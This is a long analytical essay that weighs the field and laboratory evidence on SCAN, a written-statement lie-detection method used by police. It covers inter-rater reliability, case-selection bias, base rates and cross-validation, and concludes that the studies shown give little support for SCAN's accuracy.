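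Because some criteria hardly varied, Bogaard and colleagues also reported raw agreement, which averaged 90.56% and ranged from 80.34% to 100%. These percentages somewhat overstate the raters' agreement because they are based only on whether a criterion was present, so a 1 from one rater and a 2 from the other count as agreement. The pronoun criterion was present in 97.4% of the accounts, and two raters who marked it present at random at that rate would agree about 95% of the time. No account contained a denial of an allegation, because the students had not been accused of anything.

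The kappas are stronger evidence of agreement. Even if Bogaard and colleagues entered the absent denials as perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1, the average for the other eleven criteria would still be about 0.75 for the true accounts. But the study compared the assistants only with the person who had taught them, so it shows only that a small team can learn to use SCAN's criteria consistently. A second team that had learned the criteria from the manual alone might be just as consistent and still score the accounts differently from the first.

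Bogaard and colleagues attribute the contrast with police work to standardisation. They describe SCAN's reliability in the field as "extremely low" and argue that a more standardised scoring system is the only way to control for it. Standardisation probably explains much of the contrast. For example, the raters counted every change in language as a sign of deceit, so they never had to decide whether the events justified it. The statements may also have been easier to score, because the students wrote about one page each on a single bad experience, while a police statement can be longer and messier. No study has separated the two explanations by having one group score statements with the fixed scale and another score the same statements without it.

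Even with standardised scoring, SCAN performed around chance level, so inconsistent scoring is a poor explanation for the result of this experiment. A defender of SCAN could answer that the fixed scale removed the skill that makes the method work, such as recognising when a change of wording is justified. This is possible, but if experienced analysts share such a skill, they should often agree about which changes are justified. Sapir could test this without knowing which statements were true, by giving several of his best students the same statements and comparing their marks.

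### What the analyst knows about the case

Analysts may also disagree because they know different things about a case. A SCAN analyst who has heard that the shop assistant was once convicted of theft may read the crossed-out "ten" more suspiciously than one who has heard that the manager has gambling debts. Sapir's advice that analysts should know nothing about the case is meant to prevent this.

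Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2013), in *Contextual Bias in Verbal Credibility Assessment*, tested how much such knowledge matters by presenting four statements with outside information that made them seem more or less credible. In the first experiment, 32 police officers analysed the statements with SCAN. In the second, 128 undergraduates used criteria from CBCA, RM or SCAN. All three methods were equally vulnerable to contextual bias. If the undergraduates were divided evenly, only about 43 used each method, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between the methods.

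The result supports Sapir's advice. On this point his procedure is better in principle than the one used with CBCA, in which the evaluator studies the case file before interviewing the child. Knowing the file helps the evaluator ask the right questions, but it could also influence the scoring.

The advice is hard to follow, though. An analyst who knows nothing about the shop can't tell whether feeding the cat was part of the job, or whether the switch from "cash" to "money" was justified. The documents can also reveal what the case is about. In Elkhart, one question on the questionnaire was whether Joyner had caused Hernandez to become missing, so anyone who analysed his answers would have known what the police wanted to find out.

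Shared knowledge of a case can raise agreement. Two detectives who both believe a suspect is guilty may pick out the same phrases as deceptive, and kappa can't distinguish this from agreement based on the text. A police force that wanted to check its SCAN analysts would have to have them assess the statements separately and without the case file.

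## Do studies of real police statements show that SCAN works?

SCAN's best results come from two field studies of statements that suspects wrote in real criminal cases, but these studies aren't strong evidence that it works because nobody knew for certain which suspects were lying. People who used the method were credited with judging roughly four statements in five correctly. The suspects had far more to lose than students who invent a bad experience for course credit, so the field studies are closer to what police do with SCAN than experiments with students are.

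### Statements from a polygraph examiner's cases

Lawrence Driscoll published the first of the two studies in 1994. He analysed 30 statements from one polygraph examiner's cases, as Vrij recounts in *Detecting Lies and Deceit* (2008). The suspects had volunteered the statements just before their polygraph tests, after being told to start at the beginning and write down everything they felt would prove they were telling the truth.

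Driscoll considered 11 of the 30 statements apparently accurate and 19 doubtful. The SCAN verdict matched his sorting for 8 of the 11 (73%) and 18 of the 19 (95%). Bogaard and colleagues give the overall accuracy as 84%, which is the average of those two percentages. The verdict matched for 26 of the 30 statements, or 87%. Both figures are well above the 63% that would have come from calling every statement doubtful.

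The best single criterion was denial of allegations, which on its own correctly classified 77% of the truth tellers and 88% of the liars, according to Vrij. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 11 or 19, so they must have been calculated on some other basis. The success of this criterion counts in SCAN's favour, and the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues could not test it because none of their students was answering an accusation.

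But Driscoll's suspects were trying to prove their honesty, so they had an obvious reason to include a flat denial. Investigators using SCAN usually ask only what happened, and an innocent writer may see no reason to deny anything.

The larger problem is how Driscoll decided which statements were accurate. Neither Vrij nor Bogaard and colleagues explain his method or say whether he used the polygraph results. If he did, the 84% measures how often two lie tests agreed, not how often SCAN was right. The two tests would also be more likely to agree because Sapir seems to have developed SCAN by matching words to polygraph results. If Driscoll relied on confessions, the polygraph could still have influenced the sorting, because an examiner has more reason to press for a confession when a suspect has just failed the test.

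Vrij adds that Driscoll does not say who applied SCAN to the statements. The experiments on contextual bias suggest that a coder who knew how the cases had turned out could have found signs that matched the outcomes.

Driscoll acknowledged that the truth was uncertain for all 30 statements, and he advised against acting on an analysis of the written statement alone. He was also worried that SCAN had classed three apparently honest suspects as deceptive. Eleven people are too few for a precise estimate. A result of 8 out of 11 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 39% to 94% (95% confidence interval).

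Even if Driscoll's error rates are accurate, SCAN's flags would be unreliable where the base rate, the share of statements that are deceptive, is low. Suppose that a police force analyses 100 statements, 20 of which are deceptive. At Driscoll's rates, SCAN would correctly flag about 19 of the 20 liars but also about 22 of the 80 truth tellers, so more than half of the people flagged would have told the truth.

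### The Home Office study

The second field study also included people who did not use SCAN. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a report for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, Smith (2001) gave 27 statements to five groups of assessors. Three groups were trained in SCAN and had, respectively, minimal, moderate and extensive experience of using it. The other two groups, experienced detectives and new recruits, had not learned SCAN and relied on their intuition and whatever experience they had.

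Police officers had already classified the statements as truthful, false or undecided based on confessions and supporting evidence. Vrij reports that the SCAN groups correctly classified at least 80% of the truthful statements and 75% of the false ones. Bogaard and colleagues put the groups' overall accuracy at 78%.

The experienced detectives did about as well without SCAN, and Smith found no clear evidence that it significantly improved an experienced investigator's ability to tell truth from deceit in a written statement. The value of a course depends on its incremental validity, which is the accuracy a method adds to what its user would achieve without it. If an officer is right 78% of the time both before and after the course, it has not made the officer more accurate.

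This result does not show that SCAN makes no difference. A study of 27 statements could easily miss a gain of ten percentage points, which amounts to fewer than three statements.

The detectives' success without SCAN is a little suspicious because in most research, according to Vrij, professional lie catchers are no better than laypeople at separating truths from lies. Smith's detectives may have been unusually good, or the statements unusually easy to judge. Or the officers who originally classified the statements may have reacted to the same things as the officers who assessed them later. If a vague alibi makes most detectives suspicious, it can lead one detective to pursue a suspect and another to call the statement false in a study, so the two would agree more often than either was right.

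The results for individual criteria also make it hard to credit SCAN for the 78%. Three criteria separated the truthful statements from the false ones as Sapir predicts. The false statements had fewer denials, more missing information and more changes of tense. But the SCAN users most often cited three other criteria: improper pronouns, lack of conviction or memory, and changes in language. Different users also cited different criteria. The users therefore probably got some of their accuracy from something other than SCAN, such as how plausible the story sounded.

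Three criteria succeeded in Smith's study, but none of them made a significant difference in the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues. Only change in language did, and that criterion made no significant difference in Smith's study. Suspects and students may lie differently, which could explain the mismatch, but Sapir teaches the same method for both.

Smith thought SCAN could be useful early in an investigation, but she did not recommend that British police adopt it. She believed the police would first have to understand fully when to apply it and what the legal consequences might be, and she urged caution before anyone considered introducing it widely. She also identified legal, procedural, training and research questions that its use in the United Kingdom would raise, including the demands on police resources.

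### What a reanalysis found

Timothy Armistead, of an investigation firm in California, re-examined Smith's raw data ten years later. In *Detecting deception in written statements*, Armistead (2011) criticised the study's design and the way it combined the results, and argued that scholars who cited it had misunderstood some of its findings and faults. He still thought the data justified more research on SCAN. His paper therefore gives SCAN's defenders a better argument against dismissing the method than for buying it.

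One of his points, which Bogaard and colleagues repeat, concerns the three statements that the police had classed as undecided. It is unclear whether Smith included them in her analyses. Nobody can score a verdict on such a statement, because there is no right answer to compare it with.

Three statements out of 27 can make a noticeable difference. For example, an assessor credited with 21 of the 27 would score 78%. If all three undecided statements counted as correct, the assessor was right on 18 of the other 24, or 75%. If all three counted as mistakes, the assessor was right on 21 of the 24, or 88%. SCAN's result on the decided statements could therefore be better or worse than the overall score suggests.

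A similar difficulty arises because SCAN users can answer "inconclusive". An analyst who reaches a verdict on 20 of 24 statements and gets 16 right is 80% accurate if the four inconclusive answers are excluded, and 67% accurate if they count as failures. A detective who wants to know how far to trust a verdict needs the first figure, while a police chief who wants to know how often the method will help needs the second.

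Armistead also said that a better study should control for officers' length of career, education, verbal intelligence, number of statements taken, and ability to spot deception before any SCAN training. The last is especially important because Smith compared different people. Equal scores could mean that SCAN added nothing, or that it helped officers who were worse at spotting lies catch up with those who were already good at it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning officers to the course and testing everyone before and after it.

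*Communication Under Stress* (2002), Adams's doctoral dissertation, is a related field study that gives some support to Armistead's call for research. It examined 60 narratives by suspects and victims, after investigation of their cases had determined whether the narratives were truthful. Deceptive narratives contained more equivocation and devoted a larger share of the text to the lead-up to the event. Truthful narratives devoted a larger share to the crime itself. They also mentioned more emotions at the end, though this difference was less clear. These findings broadly match what would be expected from SCAN's criteria on conviction, structure and emotions.

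A statistical model that used six features of the narratives classified 82.1% of them correctly, but this was not a test of SCAN. The strongest sign of truth was unique sensory detail, which is a criterion in RM but not in SCAN. Negation pointed towards deception, yet Sapir's favourite sign of truth, "I did not do it", contains a negation. Adams also tested the model on the same narratives used to fit it, and models usually do worse on new cases. Like Driscoll and Smith, Adams had to accept the investigators' conclusions about who had lied.

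### How a guess can look accurate

Investigators' conclusions are a poor standard for judging SCAN if SCAN helped to produce them. Bogaard and colleagues raise this possibility for both Driscoll's study and Smith's. When an analyst wrongly calls a statement truthful, the police may stop investigating its writer and never find the evidence that would expose the mistake. The case then can't enter a study that accepts only solved cases. The same concern arises in polygraph research. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, note that many field studies relied on confessions, and that some critics believe this makes the polygraph look more accurate than it is.

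An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A police force has statements from 50 liars and 50 truth tellers, and its analyst judges each one by tossing a coin. Assume the following:

- The coin calls half of each group deceptive.
- Detectives interrogate only the people called deceptive.
- Of the liars they interrogate, 80% confess, and no truth teller does.
- Other evidence, such as a fingerprint or a recording, later settles one in five of the cases without a confession, whatever the coin said.
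- A researcher then counts only the settled cases.

| Writers and verdict | Cases | Settled by confession | Settled by other evidence | How the researcher counts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars called deceptive | 25 | 20 | 1 | 21 right |
| Liars called truthful | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 wrong |
| Truth tellers called deceptive | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 wrong |
| Truth tellers called truthful | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 right |
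| Total | 100 | 20 | 16 | 26 right, 10 wrong |

The researcher finds that the analyst was right in 26 of the 36 settled cases, or 72%, but the analyst was right in only 50 of all 100 cases. The researcher can't count 40 of the analyst's 50 mistakes because they are in the 64 unsettled cases. If no other evidence turned up, the researcher could count only the 20 confessions, and the coin would appear to be right every time.

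The bias arises because the detectives interrogate only one group. If they interrogated everyone and the same share of liars confessed, the researcher would have 52 settled cases, and the analyst would be right in 26 of them, or 50%.

False confessions would raise the coin's apparent accuracy further. Vrij warns that detectives who believe a SCAN verdict may use persuasive interrogation techniques on an innocent suspect, who may then confess. Suppose that five of the 25 truth tellers called deceptive do so. The researcher counts them as liars the analyst caught, and the apparent accuracy rises to 31 out of 40, or 78%. (The match with the SCAN groups' figure in Smith's study is a coincidence.)

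Smith's assessors were not the original analysts. An assessor who tossed a new coin for each of the 36 settled cases would be right about 18 times, because the new tosses are unrelated to the original ones. But suppose the first analyst followed a worthless rule, such as calling any statement with a crossing-out deceptive, when liars and truth tellers cross out words equally often. A later assessor who followed the same rule would reach the same verdicts and so also be right 72% of the time.

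This bias could arise even if nobody used SCAN in the original cases. Detectives choose whom to interrogate partly by whose story sounds wrong to them. If the assessors in a later study find the same stories suspicious, their judgments will partly match the detectives' choices, whether or not they have taken a SCAN course. This could help explain why experienced detectives did so well in Smith's study without using any method.

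Case selection could also make the denial criterion look more accurate than it is. A liar who writes "I did not do it" may be more determined than one who avoids saying so, and less likely to confess later. If so, determined liars would be identified less often, and the known liars would disproportionately be people who never quite denied the act. Denials would then look like a sign of honesty even if liars as a whole wrote them as often as honest people. Neither Driscoll's study nor Smith's can rule this out.

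None of this shows whether selection inflated the 84% or the 78%, or by how much. In the invented sample, known liars far outnumber known truth tellers, and the coin appears more accurate on the liars. Driscoll's results have the same pattern, but Smith's SCAN users did slightly better on the truthful statements. Both figures could be roughly correct, but a worthless method could have produced similar ones.

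A field study could avoid much of the problem if analysts recorded their verdicts before the investigation and kept them from the detectives. The researcher would then check only the verdicts in cases settled by evidence independent of the statement, whether or not the suspect confessed. Such cases may be rare, which is one reason researchers turned to controlled experiments, where they know the truth from the start.

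### The claim of "above 95%"

LSI gives a higher figure than any of these. Its website, as quoted by ProPublica, says that a "validation survey conducted in a U.S. governmental agency" supports the accuracy of SCAN, and that its validity, when "compared to other methods", was "above 95%". LSI does not name the agency there, cite the survey or link to it.

It isn't clear what the number measures. "Compared to other methods" could mean that SCAN was more accurate than other methods on statements the agency knew to be true or false. It could also mean that SCAN agreed with another method, such as the polygraph, in more than 95% of cases, which would be weak evidence of accuracy unless the other method was accurate. "Survey" is also ambiguous, since it might mean a review of case files or a questionnaire in which officers said how well SCAN had worked for them.

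A reader who wanted to check the claim would need the report itself, with answers to at least these questions.

| What a reader would need to know | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many statements were there, and how did the agency choose them? | A survey of solved cases can make a guess look accurate |
| How many were deceptive? | If 96 in 100 were, calling all of them deceptive would score 96% |
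| How did the agency establish the truth, and did it do so independently of SCAN? | Otherwise the verdict may have helped to produce its own confirmation |
| What did the analysts know about each case? | They may have judged the evidence, not the words |
| What happened to inconclusive verdicts? | Leaving them out usually raises the percentage |
| How many honest writers did the analysts call deceptive? | One overall figure can hide many false accusations |

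In Driscoll's study, SCAN was right on about 95% of the doubtful statements but wrong on three of the 11 that seemed accurate. A seller of SCAN could truthfully advertise the 95% figure without mentioning those three errors.

In his workbook, Sapir claims more modestly that many of his former students consider SCAN equal to the polygraph "if not better than that". Vrij remarks that anyone who applied SCAN to this sentence would worry about its vagueness, because it suggests that Sapir does not know how accurate his method is.

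The solved cases that LSI cites as confirmation cannot replace the survey, because the coin toss in the invented example also led to 20 confessions.

An accuracy above 95% would be extraordinary for a verbal method, given that CBCA and RM average around 70% in the laboratory. If LSI has evidence of such accuracy, publishing the survey would improve SCAN's reputation more than the anonymous testimonials on its website do. If LSI named only the agency, a reader could still request the report under the US Freedom of Information Act.

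## Does SCAN separate true from false accounts in controlled experiments?

Researchers have tested SCAN in several controlled experiments, mostly on students, and it has not separated true accounts from false ones in any of them. Most were too small to prove much on their own. The largest, by Bogaard and colleagues, is precise enough to show that total scores on SCAN's criteria separate true from false accounts clearly less well than Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) or Reality Monitoring (RM) usually does, at least when students write about a bad experience.

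### Two mock thefts

For his 1994 thesis, *The language of deceit*, Stephen Porter recruited 60 undergraduates for what he called research on "security effectiveness". Some committed a theft, supposedly to test a new security guard, while others did a similar but harmless task. An interviewer then questioned the students, who each gave a true alibi, a partly false account, a completely false alibi or a truthful confession. Porter offered them money for convincing the interviewer. He and Yuille published the results in 1996.

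Porter checked the transcripts for 18 features of language. According to Bogaard and colleagues, only three of them came from SCAN: unnecessary connecting words, pronouns, and the structure of the statement. None of the three differed significantly between true and false accounts. The features that did differ were the amount of detail, coherence, and admissions of a lack of memory, all of them CBCA criteria. The dishonest students used about as many words as the honest ones but gave much less detail.

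This was only a partial test of SCAN. It left out most of the criteria, and the students answered an interviewer aloud, whereas Sapir wants an unprompted written statement.

A later experiment was much closer to his procedure. In *Does the truth come out in the writing?*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2012) asked 61 people to write down what they had just been doing. Snook (2013) describes the set-up in his Blue Line column *Science BEAT*. One group spent half an hour on ordinary activities and wrote about them truthfully. The other two groups did some ordinary things, such as talking to a friend, and also committed a mock theft. One of these groups lied only about the theft, and the other lied about everything. The researchers asked everyone to be convincing, give as much detail as possible and not change anything they had written.

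Six coders, who did not know the purpose of the study, looked for 13 SCAN criteria and eight RM criteria. Neither the total SCAN score nor any single SCAN criterion separated the truth tellers from either group of liars. Snook puts SCAN's accuracy between 50% and 60%. RM separated the truth tellers from both groups, and its accuracy was about 71% when the liars had lied about everything.

The group that lied only about the theft is especially relevant to police work, because most real liars also change only part of a true story. SCAN should be good at finding where such a story leaves something out, but it did not work on this group's statements either.

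The experiment was small, though. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 20 people. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which truth tellers outscored liars on RM by an average *d* of 0.55. If SCAN had worked that well, a comparison of 20 truth tellers with 20 liars would have found a significant difference only about 40% of the time. *Strong, but Wrong* therefore goes too far in concluding, partly from this experiment, that all the SCAN criteria except pronouns are known to lack diagnostic accuracy. The more persuasive result is that RM separated truth tellers from liars using the same statements on which SCAN failed, so the true and false statements did differ in ways that could be detected.

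### Longer statements and trained officers

In *Using an Example Statement Increases Information but Does Not Increase Accuracy*, Bogaard, Meijer and Vrij (2014) tried to make lies in written statements easier to detect. Participants each wrote one true and one invented account of a negative event. Before writing, only one of the two groups read an example of a detailed statement, which showed them how much information the researchers wanted.

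The example led people to write significantly longer statements, but it did not help SCAN, CBCA or RM distinguish true statements from false ones. CBCA and RM scores still differed between true and false statements, but SCAN scores did not. Because SCAN did no better with longer statements, it is less likely that the method fails in laboratories because students write too little.

In all these experiments, the researchers applied the criteria themselves, and in the last two they added up the scores, which SCAN analysts do not do in practice. The first study in *SCAN as an investigative tool* is valuable because it tested the judgement of trained police officers. These officers and two comparison groups judged four statements about traffic accidents, and Bogaard and colleagues report the average accuracy of each group:

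| Who judged the statements | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Police officers using SCAN | 68% |
| Police officers without SCAN | 72% |
| Students without SCAN | 65% |

Officers trained in SCAN were right 68% of the time, well above chance, but officers without the training did at least as well, and students came close. The study therefore gives no sign that SCAN training improved on the accuracy officers had without it. Nor does it show that the training made anyone worse, because the difference between the two police groups was not significant.

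Four statements are too few to show how SCAN performs on others. If one of the liars happened to be unusually clumsy, nearly everyone would catch that person, and all three averages would rise. Testing another hundred officers would only make the average for these four statements more precise. The comparison between groups is more useful than the 68% because everyone judged the same statements, but it could also change with different ones.

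### Two accounts from each of 117 students

The 2016 experiment had far more statements. Each of the 117 psychology and mental health students from Maastricht University wrote about a financial, emotional or physical setback from the past few months, and invented another that had not happened to them, their friends or their family. They had up to five minutes to think of the stories and as long as they liked to write them. About half wrote the true account first. The two types of account were almost equally long, averaging 265 and 262 words.

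Because each student wrote both a true and a false account, personal habits largely cancel out. A student who often drops "I" or crosses out words probably does so in both.

Bogaard herself was the rater who had taken the SCAN course. All four raters knew the study's aim but not which accounts were true.

Bogaard and colleagues dropped the denials criterion, averaged the two raters' scores for each account, and added up the remaining 11 criteria. The total could range from −10, for an account with every sign of deception and no sign of truth, to 12 for the reverse. True accounts scored 5.33 on average and false ones 5.15, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.44).

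They report a *d* of 0.12, but the means and standard deviations they give yield about 0.08. Even at 0.12, a randomly chosen true account would score higher than a randomly chosen false one only about 53% of the time. At 0.55, the *d* that Vrij and colleagues report for both CBCA and RM in adults, it would do so about 65% of the time.

A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. Here the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published results, runs from a *d* of about −0.13, with liars scoring slightly higher, to about 0.30. SCAN could therefore have a small real effect that this experiment did not detect. An effect as large as the average for CBCA or RM is very unlikely for accounts of this kind.

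The individual criteria look much like chance too:

| Criterion | Present in true accounts | Present in false accounts | Does the difference fit SCAN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social introduction | 76.9% | 87.2% | No |
| Structure of the statement | 67.5% | 56.4% | Yes |
| Emotions | 83.8% | 76.1% | Yes |
| Objective and subjective time | 62.4% | 69.2% | No |
| First person singular, past tense | 92.3% | 94.0% | No |
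| Pronouns | 97.4% | 97.4% | No difference |
| Change in language | 12.0% | 24.8% | Yes |
| Spontaneous corrections | 56.4% | 58.1% | Yes |
| Lack of conviction or memory | 18.8% | 16.4% | No |
| Out-of-sequence or extraneous information | 21.4% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Missing information | 75.0% | 67.5% | No, but see below |

The 75.0% for missing information is probably a misprint for 65.0%. No whole number of students out of 117 gives 75.0%, but 76 students gives 65.0%, and only the lower figure fits the coefficient that Bogaard and colleagues report for this criterion. If it is a misprint, missing information was slightly more common in the false accounts, as SCAN predicts, and not less common, as the printed percentages suggest. Six criteria would then fit SCAN's predictions and four would contradict them.

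The students introduced people properly, by role and name, more often in the stories they made up, which is one of the larger contradictions of SCAN. Perhaps they felt they had to explain who their invented characters were.

The average scores for the six signs of truth add up to 7.02 for both the true and the false accounts. The small difference in the totals came entirely from the signs of deception, and more than two thirds of it came from one sign, change in language.

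### Why 59% and 65% are too high

A plain total gives every criterion the same weight, which might hide useful information. Bogaard and colleagues therefore also used discriminant analysis, which finds the weights that best separate two groups. With those weights, the 11 criteria correctly classified 59% of the true accounts and 65% of the false ones, a total of 145 of the 234 accounts.

Those figures are too optimistic because the researchers chose the weights and tested them on the same accounts. Among 11 criteria, a few will differ between the two groups by chance, and the weights that best fit this sample rely partly on those differences. If the researchers had replaced the criteria with 11 columns of random numbers, the best weights would still have classified about 59% of the accounts correctly on average, but they would do no better than a coin toss on new accounts.

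Cross-validation deals with this problem by testing a formula on data that weren't used to choose its weights. In a common version, the researcher sets one account aside, calculates the weights from all the others and uses them to classify the account that was left out. The researcher repeats this for every account. A coincidence that helps to classify the accounts used to calculate the weights usually doesn't help to classify the one left out.

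After cross-validation, the criteria correctly classified 53% of the true accounts and 49.6% of the false ones, or 120 of the 234 accounts overall (51%). That was three more than expected by chance, compared with 28 more in the first analysis.

Even accuracy rates of 59% and 65% would not have measured SCAN as Sapir teaches it, because the analysis could reverse his rules where that fitted the data better. It reversed five of the 11 criteria. In the resulting formula, introducing a friend properly in the statement counted towards deception, and writing "I think" counted towards truth.

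Bogaard and colleagues had taken 32 of the students from the control group of their 2014 experiment, so they repeated the analysis with only the 85 new students and got a similar result. The criteria correctly classified 63% of the true accounts and 58% of the false ones before cross-validation, and 55% and 50% after it.

### The one sign that differed

Change in language appeared in 29 of the 117 false accounts and 14 of the 117 true ones. The odds of a change were 29 to 88 for false accounts and 14 to 103 for true ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.4.

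The published paper lists 0.79 as an odds ratio, which is wrong. That number is the square of the coefficient beside it, −0.89, and all ten rows of the table contain the same error. The correct odds ratio is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, which is 0.41 for true accounts relative to false ones, or about 2.4 for false accounts relative to true ones. The table also lists an odds ratio of 0.00 for spontaneous corrections, which would normally mean that one group made none, although more than half the accounts in each group contained some. The mistake does not affect the counts.

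This result is the best experimental evidence in favour of any SCAN criterion, but it is borderline. Bogaard and colleagues required a *p* value below 0.01 because they were testing ten criteria. The coefficient and its standard error imply a *p* of about 0.013, which just misses that threshold. A second comparison, based on the strength of the sign as well as its presence, fell below 0.01. The difference also appeared among the 85 new students alone, but they made up most of the sample, so this was not an independent replication. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher had found no difference for any criterion.

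Suppose the result is real and an analyst judges accounts only by change in language, calling an account false if it contains a change and true if it does not. In this sample, the analyst would correctly classify 29 false accounts and 103 true ones, or 132 of 234 (56%), but would miss 88 of the 117 false accounts.

The sign could still be worth studying, particularly since neither CBCA nor RM uses it. Bogaard and colleagues suggest investigating it further, once someone has defined it properly. If the true percentages are near 25% and 12%, an experiment with about 190 liars and 190 truth tellers would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would cost little, and LSI could fund it without revealing more about its method than its students already know.

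### What a flag means when few statements are false

Half the accounts in the experiment were false, so its flags, like those in Driscoll's study, would be less reliable in a population with fewer liars. If 100 of 1,000 statements were false, then at the experiment's rates a change in language would appear in about 25 of the false statements and about 108 of the 900 true ones, so only 19% of the flagged statements would be false.

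The general formula is

share of flagged statements that are false = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of false statements that the test flags, and *f* is the share of true statements that it flags by mistake. For change in language, *h* is 0.248 and *f* is 0.120. The same formula gives the results for the 11 SCAN criteria after cross-validation and for RM, if RM is right about 71% of liars and 71% of truth tellers.

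| Base rate | Change in language | All 11 SCAN criteria | RM at 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 51% | 71% |
| 20% | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| 10% | 19% | 10.5% | 21% |

A flag from the 11 criteria together is almost useless at any base rate. When one statement in ten is false, a flag raises the chance that a statement is false from 10% to 10.5%. The change in language criterion roughly doubles the chance, but more than four in five of the people it flags would still be honest. RM has nearly the same problem, so an officer who switched from SCAN to a better method would still need to know the base rate before acting on a result.

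The absence of a change in language is even less informative, since about 9% of the unflagged statements would be false, compared with 10% of all statements. An analyst who relied on changes in language would be right about 817 times out of 1,000, while somebody who called every statement true would be right 900 times.

Nobody knows what share of the statements that police send to SCAN analysts are false. It may well be above 10% when detectives already have reason to suspect the writer, and it is probably lower when they ask everybody in an office for a statement after a theft.

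### Students with little to lose

Defenders of SCAN can reply that students who make up a story for a researcher are not like suspects. The Maastricht students received one course credit or a €7.50 voucher for taking part, and they did not risk arrest if their story was unconvincing. A suspect who may go to prison has a reason to choose every word carefully, and SCAN is supposed to reveal those choices.

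Bogaard and colleagues reply that SCAN assumes only that the language of liars differs, not why or when, so any differences should also appear in a laboratory. This is a good answer to the method as Sapir teaches it, since he doesn't say how much the writer must have at stake. But some of the signs might still appear only under serious pressure, such as crossings-out caused by the strain of hiding something.

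But pressure affects honest people too. Vrij points out that truth tellers can feel the same emotions as liars, particularly when they know they are under scrutiny or fear that nobody will believe them. An innocent suspect may cross out a time because a mistake could be dangerous, or write "I think" to avoid sounding too certain. Higher stakes could make SCAN's signs more common among both liars and truth tellers without making them easier to tell apart.

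The liars' incentives and tasks also varied between experiments. Porter offered money for a convincing performance, and Nahari, Vrij and Fisher had their liars commit a mock theft and then try to hide it. SCAN did not separate true from false accounts in either experiment, although neither put liars under nearly as much pressure as a real investigation. RM did find differences in the experiments that compared the methods, so at least some of the lies were serious enough to leave traces, though they may have been too trivial to leave the ones SCAN looks for.

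Researchers have met the same objection over facial expressions. The psychologist Paul Ekman claimed that anyone could learn to detect lies from them with more than 95% accuracy, and a defender could dismiss the poor laboratory results because the liars had little to fear. Vrij describes how a Canadian team studied lies with higher stakes, using 52 people who had appealed on television for the return of a missing relative. Courts had convicted half of them of murdering that relative. Using expressions of emotion, the team correctly classified about 56% of the liars and 82% of the truth tellers, or 69% overall, which is well below the accuracy Ekman claimed. The result doesn't show how well SCAN would do, but the study shows that researchers can study lies with serious consequences if they find suitable cases.

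In *'Language of lies'* (Nahari, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2019), which came out of a workshop of nine researchers and three practitioners, the verbal lie detection expert Pär Anders Granhag argues that laboratory experiments pay too little attention to context. They usually end when somebody judges a statement true or false, but in a real case that judgement is at most a starting point. Police interviewers also have several aims at once, such as obtaining information and keeping the suspect willing to talk.

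In the same paper, Paul Taylor and two colleagues point out that most experiments compare the average scores of liars and truth tellers, but an investigator wants to know whether one particular person is lying. That requires a cut-off score that works across settings. They examined two interviewing techniques that rely on the number of details people give. With a cut-off strict enough to avoid accusing any truth teller, the techniques would miss about 60% of lies on average, and the results varied enormously between studies. A cut-off that suited one sample could classify every truth teller in another as a liar.

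This criticism applies to SCAN's better-researched competitors, and it is a reason not to treat RM's 71% as the accuracy a police force should expect. A method can separate liars from truth tellers on average and still be unsuitable for individual cases. The criticism does not help SCAN, however, because no cut-off is suitable for a method that cannot separate the two groups even on average.

Bogaard and colleagues suggest another possible reason for SCAN's poor results. Most signs of lying are weak when an observer only looks for them, and newer interviewing methods try to strengthen them, for instance by asking questions that a liar has not prepared for. In SCAN, the writer produces a statement without being questioned. This may limit its accuracy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because RM coders also only read the finished statements.

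### Few studies by few people

Several of the experiments are not independent, so they corroborate one another less than separate studies would. The 2014 and 2016 studies share 32 participants, so the second is partly a reanalysis of the first. Vrij co-authored both of them and the 2012 study, and Bogaard and Meijer worked on both Maastricht studies. If these researchers misunderstood how to apply a criterion, they may have made the same mistake each time. Two other teams worked separately from them, but Porter and Yuille, in Canada, tested only three criteria, and Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke used only four statements.

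Most of the research on SCAN comes from Bogaard's team, whereas Vrij and colleagues note that meta-analyses of CBCA and RM in adults each drew on more than 20 laboratories. A reader who distrusts Bogaard's team has little other research to rely on, although the other groups did not find that SCAN worked either. There is also no obvious way the Maastricht raters could have made SCAN fail, since they scored it consistently and did not know which accounts were true.

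The evidence does not seem to have grown much since 2016. In their 2022 review, Vrij and colleagues still concluded that laboratory research had found no evidence that SCAN works as a lie detection tool. *SCANning for truth*, the survey of practitioners and scholars published in print in 2024, did not test the method's accuracy.

The most useful new experiment would be run by a team with no stake in the outcome, preferably using a procedure Sapir had agreed to. It would include many more than four statements, some by people answering an accusation. It would compare the judgments of experienced SCAN analysts, working in their usual way, with those of equally experienced officers who had not taken the course.

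## Can SCAN help an investigation even if it cannot detect lies?

SCAN could help detectives without detecting lies if the passages it marks led them to ask better questions than they would have asked anyway. Nobody seems to have tested this. The experiments on students don't settle the matter, because a gap in a story can be worth asking about even when the writer is honest. "After a while it went in the safe" should make a detective ask who put the money there, whether or not liars write "after a while" more often than other people.

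LSI made this kind of argument in its reply to ProPublica, writing that analysts find information in a text, outside investigation then confirms it, and these confirmations are "the rock upon which SCAN is based". LSI says tens of thousands of former students have used SCAN to solve hundreds of thousands of cases. The Texas Rangers, a state detective force whose officers have taken the course, were more cautious. They called each interviewing technique one tool on a belt and said they must independently corroborate statements and confessions whichever technique they use.

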